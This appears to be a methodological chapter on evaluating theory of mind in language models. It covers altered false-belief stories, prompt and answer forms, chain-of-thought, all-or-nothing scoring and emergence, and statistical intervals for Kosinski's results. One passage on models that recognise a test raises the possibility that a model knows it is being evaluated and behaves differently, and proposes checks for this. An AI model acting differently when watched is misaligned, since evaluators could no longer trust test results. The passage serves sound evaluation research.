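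The swan argument does not really address Ullman's objection, since he accepts that the model passed most of Kosinski's original tasks and questions only how it did so. Kosinski was right that eight stories are too few to estimate a failure rate, but better figures now exist, including those from his own final battery. His second reply arguably supports Ullman's starting point. If experiments can never prove that an ability is absent, it makes sense to ask for evidence from those who say it is present.

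The third reply is harder to dismiss, because someone who knows how to multiply can still get 213 × 261 wrong by losing track of a digit. Failing an altered question is evidence against an ability only if the alteration has not made the question harder in some other way. Ullman has since moved towards this view. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, warn that altered stories may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind.

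Transparency can explain very little, however, because only two of Ullman's eight stories have transparent containers. A model does not need to understand transparency to work out that Sam knows what she put in the bag, or that Mark knows where he put the cat.

Ullman chose not to publish a larger set of stories or a program for generating them, because developers could then train models on the stories. But without a larger set, nobody could have answered Kosinski's objection about numbers. Shapira and colleagues published their larger set, which other researchers could use to find out why models fail.

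### Spelling out the missing step

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) used this material to test Kosinski's explanation. With their method, SCALPEL, they take a story that a model gets wrong, add one step of the reasoning that a human reader would supply, and see whether the model then gets it right. If the model failed because that step was missing, its score should rise.

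Pi and colleagues used 14 stories about labelled, transparent containers. In one of them, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They ran each story 20 times on both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, at a temperature of 1. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
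|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
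| Anna looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

If the models had failed because they didn't understand the word "transparent", saying that anyone can see inside should have helped, but it made no difference. This is good evidence against Kosinski's explanation for these two models, though not direct evidence about text-davinci-003, which the study did not include. His more general point is better supported. GPT-4 went from 20% to 90% once the story said that Anna recognised the contents, so it could use this information when the story provided it. Without it, GPT-4 usually failed to work out that someone who looks at a clear container of ice cream will know that it holds ice cream.

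Pi and colleagues added the last two wordings to check whether something else had caused the improvement. The extra sentence makes the story longer and puts more text between the label and the question, but an equally long sentence about recognising the label raised GPT-4's score only to 27%. A sentence that mentions Anna's mind without saying that she knows the contents raised it to 56%. Neither increase is large enough to explain the 90%. "Visualises" is an odd choice of word, though, because a person could also visualise the jam named on the label.

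There is also a problem with the 90%, because saying that Anna recognises what is inside comes close to saying what she believes. The model then only has to rely on a stated fact about Anna rather than the words on the label. As Pi and colleagues argue, that still takes more than matching the story to a familiar pattern, since the new wording is no closer to the standard test than the old wording was. But a test of theory of mind is supposed to measure whether the model can infer what people know from what they see, and GPT-4 needed help with that step.

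Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpret the study more favourably. They attribute many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, not to a failure to represent beliefs, because a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The results don't support this very well, because telling the models the relevant fact about the container did not help, whereas telling GPT-4 what Anna learned by looking did. Pi and colleagues themselves consider inferring what someone learns by looking to be a crucial part of theory of mind.

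We also don't know how easy these stories are for people. Pi and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people did relatively poorly on the contents task when the container was transparent. If many people also rely on the label, a model's failure for the same reason is not specific to machines. Anyone who writes altered stories should therefore test them on people before calling the changes trivial.

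A tester can also check whether a change simply makes the story harder by comparing it with a change of the same length that does not affect the answer. For example, the bag in the popcorn story could be made of transparent plastic in one version and thick blue plastic in another. If the model's answer is still "chocolate" for both bags, which is right only for the blue one, the extra words are not the problem. If its answers become erratic for both, the sentence about the plastic is causing the errors, and the failure on the transparent bag shows little about how the model handles beliefs.

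### How recent models do

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories, two for each of the seven alterations they used from Ullman's eight. They tested mainly reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. They also tested one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, with reasoning switched off. For each story, they gave one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half a point for a partly correct response.

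| Model | Contents stories (8 points) | Transfer stories in which someone tells the character (2 points) | Transfer stories in which the character could see the object (4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The models now handle most of the alterations that text-davinci-003 failed, including the transparent container with a misleading label. But in one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude first said that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. They gave it half a point, which is generous, since asking "why?" can suggest that the answer was wrong.

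Nearly all the remaining failures were on stories in which the character returns to find the object in a transparent container or on top of something. GPT-4 scored 0% on the same two alterations in 2023. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room, which a model trained largely on text lacks. But the same models understood that a person can see into a transparent container with a misleading label, so they don't lack a general grasp of transparency. The transfer story itself seems more likely to cause the errors. In one of these stories, Lin moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

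People may not find the intended answer obvious either. Claude's summary of the story ends with Adu coming home and does not mention him looking around, so some readers might also say that he would first go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on these stories. A version in which Adu sees the flower on the suitcase as he comes in would show whether the models are missing the same step as in the ice-cream story.

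These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the theory-of-mind scores of leading models as high but brittle under simple changes. Some researchers now build the controls into every item. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses only stories designed so that a model could not pass by choosing the most recent word, copying from the text or recognising a standard template.

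Ordinary true-belief stories remain useful as well. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, with separate scores for false and true beliefs. If F is the share of false-belief questions that a model gets right and T the share of true-belief questions, a simple measure of whether it takes the character's knowledge into account is

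D = F + T − 1

Suppose a model ignores what the character knows and, in a fraction b of all stories, answers as if the character is mistaken. Then F = b and T = 1 − b, so D is zero for any b. A model that always answers correctly has a D of 1.

| Model | False belief (F) | True belief (T) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 0.19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 0.29 |
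| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 0.28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 0.36 |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 0.37 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. For o1, more effort improved the true-belief score and hardly changed the false-belief score. For o3-mini, it raised the false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% and lowered the true-belief score by the same 37 points. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have reported that more reasoning made o3-mini almost perfect, when it had only made the model more likely to answer that the character is wrong.

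## Choose the prompt and the form of the answer

Even when a story has good controls, the tester has to decide how to ask the question and what to count as the answer. These choices can change the score as much as a new version of the model does.

### Four ways to take an answer

| Form | What the tester does | What it can miss | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing probabilities | Reads the probabilities of two candidate words and takes the higher one | That the model would have written something else | The two candidates, since no other answer counts |
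| Sentence completion | Lets the model finish "John will look in the" | Right answers that begin with an unexpected word | A hint in the verb |
| Multiple choice | Lists the possible answers and asks for a letter | A right answer from a model that doesn't reply with a letter | The list of candidates |
| Reasoning first | Asks for intermediate steps, then the answer | Sound reasoning that ends in "it depends" | The method, if the prompt includes worked examples |

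Comparing probabilities is the easiest form for a model to pass. If "basket" has a probability of 3% and "box" 2%, the model passes, though it would nearly always have written something else. The comparison is also often impossible, because many commercial models, including GPT-4 when Shapira and colleagues tested it, do not provide the probabilities.

The score on a completion task depends on the exact words the model writes. Shapira and colleagues reran Kosinski's program on the model he had scored at 93%. The model clearly failed two of the 20 transfer tasks, and on a third it gave the right answer but did not begin with the expected word. Its transfer score was therefore 90% if that answer counts as correct and 85% otherwise, while Kosinski had reported 100%.

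The verb can also be a clue to the answer. Trott and colleagues suggest a linguistic explanation for the bias towards false beliefs after "thinks". Someone who is sure where a book is would usually say that John knows where it is, so "thinks" weakly implies that he is wrong.

### How much the form changes the score

Shapira and colleagues compared three forms on 400 questions each from SocialIQa and ToMi. They asked for reasoning without giving any worked examples.

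| Questions | Version | Probabilities | Multiple choice | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa | text-davinci-003 | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| SocialIQa | GPT-3.5-turbo | not available | 67% | 69% |
| SocialIQa | GPT-4 | not available | 79% | 72% |
| ToMi | text-davinci-003 | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| ToMi | GPT-3.5-turbo | not available | 70% | 73% |
| ToMi | GPT-4 | not available | 70% | 73% |

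On SocialIQa, text-davinci-003 gained 13 points when only the form of the answer changed, while GPT-4 lost 7 points when it had to reason before answering. With 400 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the small gains on ToMi may be due to chance.

The form of the answer matters even more when comparing versions of a model. In Sap and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-003 was far ahead of text-davinci-002 on SocialIQa only when the models had to answer with a letter. The gap was wider still in Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where text-davinci-002 scored 19%, 41 points behind text-davinci-003. Guessing would be expected to score 33%. A tester who used only multiple choice could have mistaken that gap for a sudden rise in social reasoning.

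Other changes of form matter little. Trott and colleagues gave their false-belief passages to 21 instruction-tuned models, first as unfinished sentences and then as questions in the format each developer had used in training. The average score rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. Kosinski's unfinished sentences therefore probably did not disadvantage the tuned versions much.

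### "Let's think step by step"

Asking a model to write out its reasoning is called chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers first did this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence could be enough. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the model the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as its answer.

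With this method, text-davinci-002 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems mentioned earlier. On MultiArith, an easier set of problems that take several steps, Kojima and colleagues also tested the older versions:

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
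| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

A tester who asked only the question would have concluded that none of the three models could do much arithmetic. Text-davinci-002's lead over text-davinci-001 grows from 10 points at the top of the table to 56 at the bottom, so a better prompt does not always shrink the gap between versions. Davinci, which had no post-training, trails text-davinci-001 in the first three rows and beats it in the last, so the prompt affects whether instruction tuning seems to have helped with arithmetic.

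Whether an ability appears to emerge with scale also depends on the prompt. GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 7% with every prompt. The largest model, davinci, scored barely higher when given the question alone, so the curve looked almost flat, but its score rose steeply when the prompt included worked reasoning.

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 wordings on text-davinci-002. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. Adding words does not help by itself, and even sensible wordings differed by more than 30 points.

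The phrase at the end of the prompt that asks for the final answer can matter as much. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. Without any reasoning, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with a phrase adapted to the yes-or-no format and 54.3% with plain "The answer is". With reasoning, it scored 54.8% with the adapted phrase and 52.3% with the plain one. Depending on the phrase, step-by-step reasoning thus seems to raise the score by 42 points or lower it by 2.

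Reasoning also lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model reasoned sensibly about exercise, diet and sleep, but then chose three of the five options when only "exercise" was scored as correct. Something similar may explain GPT-4's lower score on SocialIQa.

### Prompts for questions about beliefs

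In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tried these methods on 16 short stories, most of them about beliefs. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them and puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under her dress. They asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.4 and marked the answers by hand. The scores for the question alone are calculated from the differences they report.

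| Version | Question only | Two examples with reasoning, plus "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | about 68% | no improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | about 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 100% |

People scored 87%. Text-davinci-002 beat the two later versions when given the question alone, but came last with the fuller prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo scored so low with the question alone mainly because it often replied that the story did not contain enough information, so that score is weak evidence of whether it could work out what Sarah believed.

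The sample is small, since repeating a story 20 times does not add new stories, and each story is worth over six points. The prompt may also have given away too much. In both worked examples, someone is absent or asleep when something changes and therefore does not know about it. A model that copied this reasoning would answer many of the test questions correctly. Shapira and colleagues warn that such prompts can lead a model to the right answers, as the owner's hints did for Clever Hans.

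Moghaddam and Honey checked for copying by using worked examples that were not about beliefs, and these also helped text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. But they tested each model only on the stories it had failed before, six for text-davinci-003 and four for GPT-4. Text-davinci-003 had scored 0% on its six, so its score could not fall. Some of the new examples were about old maps and satellite pictures that no longer matched reality, which is close to the logic of an outdated belief. Others, such as one about a woman who takes her roommate's lunch by mistake, were less similar, so they are better evidence that the models had learned more than one pattern from the prompt.

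Text-davinci-002 was the only version trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training might have enabled the others to use the prompts. But such training cannot be necessary in general, because the same sentence had raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith by 61 points.

Worked examples seem to help more reliably than asking the model to reason. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 6 points from "Let's think step by step", 25 from worked examples, and 41 from both together. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* also finds that, in other studies of theory of mind, worked examples generally raise scores, while asking for steps without examples helps inconsistently and can lower them.

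### Separating a bad prompt from a missing ability

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends true-belief stories as a baseline. If a model also fails on these, it may not have understood the story, so its failure on false-belief stories shows little about theory of mind. The comparison can also reveal a bad prompt, if the tester asks both kinds of question in the same form.

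This check would not have caught everything. Moghaddam and Honey included 16 stories about things like photographs and maps, which people found about as easy as the stories about beliefs. GPT-3.5-turbo did better on these than both older versions, so it could handle the form of the question. But it still avoided committing to an answer when the question was about a person, and only reading the answers revealed this.

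### Models that reason before answering

Comparing text-davinci-003's next word with the answer of a reasoning model such as GPT-5 changes both the model version and the form of the answer. Testers should report the amount of reasoning along with the prompt, because that setting alone can greatly change a false-belief score, as it did for o3-mini.

The form of the task still matters for these newer models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave models 440 false-belief tasks in two forms. In one, the model read a story and had to answer every question about it correctly. In the other, it had to move characters and objects to produce the same beliefs.

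| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The order of the models is reversed. GPT-5's two averages are close, but it passed 62 tasks only by answering and 74 others only by acting. Slater and colleagues had expected acting to be harder, and suggest that training models to carry out tasks may have made acting more familiar to GPT-5. All four models date from 2025.

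### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a particular test and give the usual answer to it, as Claude did with the story of the flower on the suitcase. This raises scores on standard stories and lowers them on controls.

A model might also realise that it is being evaluated and behave differently than in ordinary use. Slater and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, "Large language models often know when they are being evaluated". They saw no sign that this had affected their own results, but that is only weak reassurance because they also say there are no established tools for investigating it. Such awareness is probably a smaller problem for measuring an ability than for predicting behaviour, because a model that knows it is taking a test still has to find the answer.

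A tester can look for both effects by putting the same story into an ordinary request, such as a message asking where to leave a note so that John will find it when he goes for his book. The tester should also ask a factual question in both settings, to check whether the new one is simply harder to follow. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests also helps, although their absence proves little.

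### A procedure

1. Write several wordings of each question before testing any version, including some without "thinks" or "believes", and keep a dated copy. Fix the temperature, the amount of reasoning and the maximum length of the answer as well, because a low limit can cut the reasoning off before the answer.

2. Find the form that suits each version on practice stories that are not part of the test. Choosing it on the test itself rewards luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks, whatever the wording. If the results for 16 wordings were independent, the best of them would score about 64% on average. Real results for the same stories are not independent, so the error would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever version the tester tried more prompts on.

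3. Test every version in one common form and again in its own best form. If the newer version leads only in the common form, it has probably become better at following the question. A lead in both is better evidence of a gain in the ability, such as text-davinci-002's lead in arithmetic with all four prompts.

4. Ask about facts and true beliefs in the same forms, and read a sample of the wrong answers for refusals, missing letters and replies that name both places.

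5. Report the lowest, middle and highest scores for each version. On SocialIQa, "55% to 68%, depending on the form" describes text-davinci-003 better than any single figure. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model with theory of mind should do well however one asks, which makes the lowest score important. The highest score matters more for finding out whether the ability is there at all, as long as the prompt has not taught the model how to answer.

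## Score the answers and check that the rise is real

The rule for combining answers into a score can make the same improvement look gradual or sudden. Under Kosinski's rule, a model failed a task if it got any prompt wrong. Each task had six prompts in February 2023 and 16 in the final battery.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a curve

Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one prompt makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it solves a task with k prompts is then

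S = aᵏ

| Single answers correct | Tasks solved, 6 prompts each | Tasks solved, 16 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 26% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 19% |
| 95% | 74% | 44% |
| 99% | 94% | 85% |

When a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to score, improving from 50% to 70% on single answers barely raises its score, while improving from 90% to 99% raises it from about 19% to 85%. Steady improvement on single answers therefore produces a score curve that stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply.

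The calculation also works in reverse. If a model solved a share S of the tasks and its errors were independent, it got a share a = S^(1/k) of the individual answers right.

| Battery | Version | Tasks solved | Implied share of single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, 6 prompts | text-davinci-001 | 30% | 82% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 70% | 94% |
| | text-davinci-003 | 93% | 99% |
| Final, 16 prompts | text-davinci-002 | 5% | 83% |
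| | text-davinci-003 | 20% | 90% |
| | GPT-4 | 75% | 98% |

The February steps of 40 and 23 points shrink to about 12 and 5. That is still a large improvement, since wrong answers fell from 18 in 100 to about 1 in 100, but it no longer looks as if an ability suddenly appeared.

The longer rule also explains part of text-davinci-003's fall from 93% to 20%. If the model had kept its February accuracy, the rule alone would have lowered its score to about 81%. To fall the rest of the way, the model would have to get about one answer in 10 wrong, instead of one in 80.

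The true-belief controls also made the test longer. Without them, a task in its final wording has four prompts, and text-davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks. If it had answered the 12 control prompts as well as the other four, with independent errors, it would have solved 0.6⁴ of the tasks, or 13%, but it solved 20%. The fall from 60% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that the model was using a shortcut, because a longer test of equal difficulty could have lowered the score as much. The altered stories by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues are better evidence, since they show which changes the model missed.

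In practice, errors are not independent. A model that misreads a story will probably miss several of its prompts, so we can infer little about individual answers from the number of solved tasks. Text-davinci-003 solved eight tasks, which accounts for 128 correct answers out of 640. In each of the other 32 tasks, it may have missed anywhere from one to all 16 prompts, so its share of correct answers could be anything from 20% to 95%. For text-davinci-002, the range is 5% to 94%. We can measure the difference between the two versions' shares only if we have their answers to each prompt.

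On Shapira and colleagues' altered stories, for example, text-davinci-003's lead over text-davinci-002 was three points by question but eight by fully solved story.

Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in marking. Kosinski's program accepted an answer if its first word matched the expected one, and he reviewed the rest by hand. He counted most of these as wrong, but some were not clearly wrong, such as when a model wrote that a detective expects to find "valuable evidence" in a container of bullets or pills. If the marking wrongly rejected 1% of a perfect model's answers, that model would solve only 85% of the 16-prompt tasks. The scoring rule is also stricter than the one researchers normally use with children, so in this respect the comparison with six-year-olds understates GPT-4's performance.

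### The argument that jumps come from the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the same arithmetic to challenge claims of sudden emergence. They started from the common finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, for example as

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The probability of a correct token is p = exp(−L), so it rises smoothly as well. But if an answer has m tokens and counts only when all of them are right, its probability is about pᵐ. The researcher could instead count how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. This number, the token edit distance, is about m(1 − p), which is a straight line in p.

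Suppose three models get each digit of a sum right with probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95%. They will get 8%, 33% and 77% of five-digit answers completely right, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When only exact answers counted, the ability to give four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, scores improved smoothly with model size.

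They also generated more test questions, because a small test cannot distinguish low accuracy from zero. On the larger test, even the smallest models got exact answers more often than chance would predict. Kosinski's final battery has the same problem as a small test. Its lowest possible score above zero is one task in 40, and models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved none. If errors were independent, a model that got 70% of single answers right would still have an 88% chance of solving no tasks.

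For models they could not run, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two measures: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The percentage is weak evidence by itself, since the most widely used measures would account for the most claims anyway. Results from LaMDA, a family of Google models, are better evidence. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers scored the same tasks with a measure that uses the probabilities themselves.

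Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. One type of network got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as it got larger. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the ability seemed to emerge. Kosinski used the same rule to score his tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported cases of emergent abilities come from the way researchers scored them, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They acknowledge that errors on successive tokens are not really independent. Their argument concerns the shape of a curve, and a model that adds correctly 77% of the time is still more useful than one that does so 8% of the time, even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly.

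Even the share of individual answers that are correct can hide gradual change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a score can rise smoothly while a pass is recorded only when the score exceeds a threshold. Kosinski's scoring applied one threshold to each answer, because it counted only the most likely word, and another to the whole task.

A tester can avoid the first threshold by recording the probability of the right word. If the company does not provide probabilities, the tester can estimate them from repeated runs at temperature 1, as Kosinski did for GPT-4. His 1,000 runs per prompt give a margin of error of about three percentage points when the probability is near 50%.

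### Thresholds that survive a smooth measure

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that some jumps still remain under smooth measures. The team trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 sets of questions against pre-training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model with a lot of training scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

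On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were the exam questions in MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, and the math word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese.

To check whether the scoring rule had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures. One was the probability of the right option. It too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which is also the measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps:

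B = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here ŷᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this required no knowledge of the answers. A model that gives 25% to each of four options has a Brier score of 0.75. One that gives 97% to a random option and 1% to each of the others averages 1.44. A model can therefore go from 1.44 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

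This answers part of the metric argument, because a smooth curve may measure something other than progress on the task. Havlík likewise concludes that the dispute depends on what a measure shows about mastery of a task, as well as on its mathematical form.

The multiple-choice format could still account for part of the threshold, since practice with multiple-choice questions lowered the threshold in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment. But Du and colleagues also used RACE, a reading test with a similar format, and scores on it improved from the start. They think MMLU shows a threshold because its questions are harder.

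Their method is hard to apply to GPT-3. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a value of 2.2 means something different for another company's model. Pre-training loss also cannot explain the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because both had the same pre-training.

### Luck in the training run

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce different models, but most studies of scale train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random starts on tasks such as addition. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test examples had 40.

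At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks handling the longer sums well and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. But a researcher who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random starts. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst digit, so they did not come from counting only exact answers. The networks also needed some minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

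Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With over 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. When they used a version with 1.5 billion parameters, every run reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

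A score near zero on a four-option test means the model did not answer with a valid letter, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the format. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 apparently differed in the same way on SocialIQa. The experiment is weaker evidence about abilities such as following what a character knows, and resetting two layers differs from training a new model.

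Testing with more stories would measure the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 more precisely. It could not show whether the same training would produce the same difference again, because OpenAI released only one of each model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and inside networks during single training runs. The review describes which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism as an open question. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) emphasises how much is predictable, citing a correlation of about −0.95 between test scores and how poorly a model predicts text, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks.

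Some of the new evidence for sudden change is weak. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They reported a sharp transition in its vocabulary that the loss did not show. But one of their measures, the number of correctly spelled words, is again all-or-nothing, because a word counts only if every letter is right.

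### How much 40 tasks can show

Even with a good scoring rule, a score from 40 tasks is only an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, from a method that captures it in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The simplest formula is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. It works badly for small samples and for shares near 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

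(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Version | Tasks solved | Published interval | Simple formula, n = 40 | Wilson interval, n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2 of 40 | 0 to 10% | −2 to 12% | 1 to 17% |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 of 40 | 11 to 29% | 8 to 32% | 10 to 35% |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 40 | 66 to 84% | 62 to 88% | 60 to 86% |

Kosinski's published intervals are too narrow. The simple formula gives exactly his figures if n is 80 instead of 40, so he seems to have counted every task twice. His significance tests fit this explanation too. He compares GPT-4's 90% on the contents tasks with its 60% on the transfer tasks and reports a chi-square of 8.07 and a p-value of 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) Counts of 36 of 40 and 24 of 40 give 8.07 with a standard correction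 for small samples. With the same correction, the real counts of 18 of 20 and 12 of 20 give 3.33 and a p-value of 0.07.

Perhaps his data had one row for each task's original stories and another for its reversed ones. These rows would not be separate observations, because a task counted as solved only if the model passed both sets. The error does not affect the scores, but it makes them look more certain than they are.

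The 40 tasks follow two templates, but the corrected intervals are still calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of false-belief stories. The uncertainty about other kinds of story is therefore greater than these intervals indicate.

### Compare the versions on the same items

Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare two counts in a small sample. On the final battery, text-davinci-002 scored 2 of 40 and text-davinci-003 scored 8 of 40. The p-value for that difference is 0.09, so it could plausibly be luck. GPT-4 scored 30 of 40, and its lead over text-davinci-003 is far too large to plausibly be luck, with a p-value below 0.00001.

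Fisher's test treats the two versions' results as independent, but both versions answered the same 40 tasks. Some tasks are harder than others for any model, and this variation obscures the difference between versions. The exact form of McNemar's test, which is a paired test, removes this variation by counting only the tasks that one version solved and the other did not. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either one, like a coin toss.

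The result depends on which tasks each version solved, which Kosinski's article does not report for these two versions:

| Tasks solved by both | Only by text-davinci-003 | Only by text-davinci-002 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

The same totals can therefore give a p-value above or below the usual threshold of 0.05. A list of the solved tasks would show which it is, without further testing.

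The rise in the February preprint, from 28 tasks to 37, is less likely to be luck. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02, and the paired test gives one between 0.004 and 0.04, depending on the overlap. The doubts come mainly from the missing controls.

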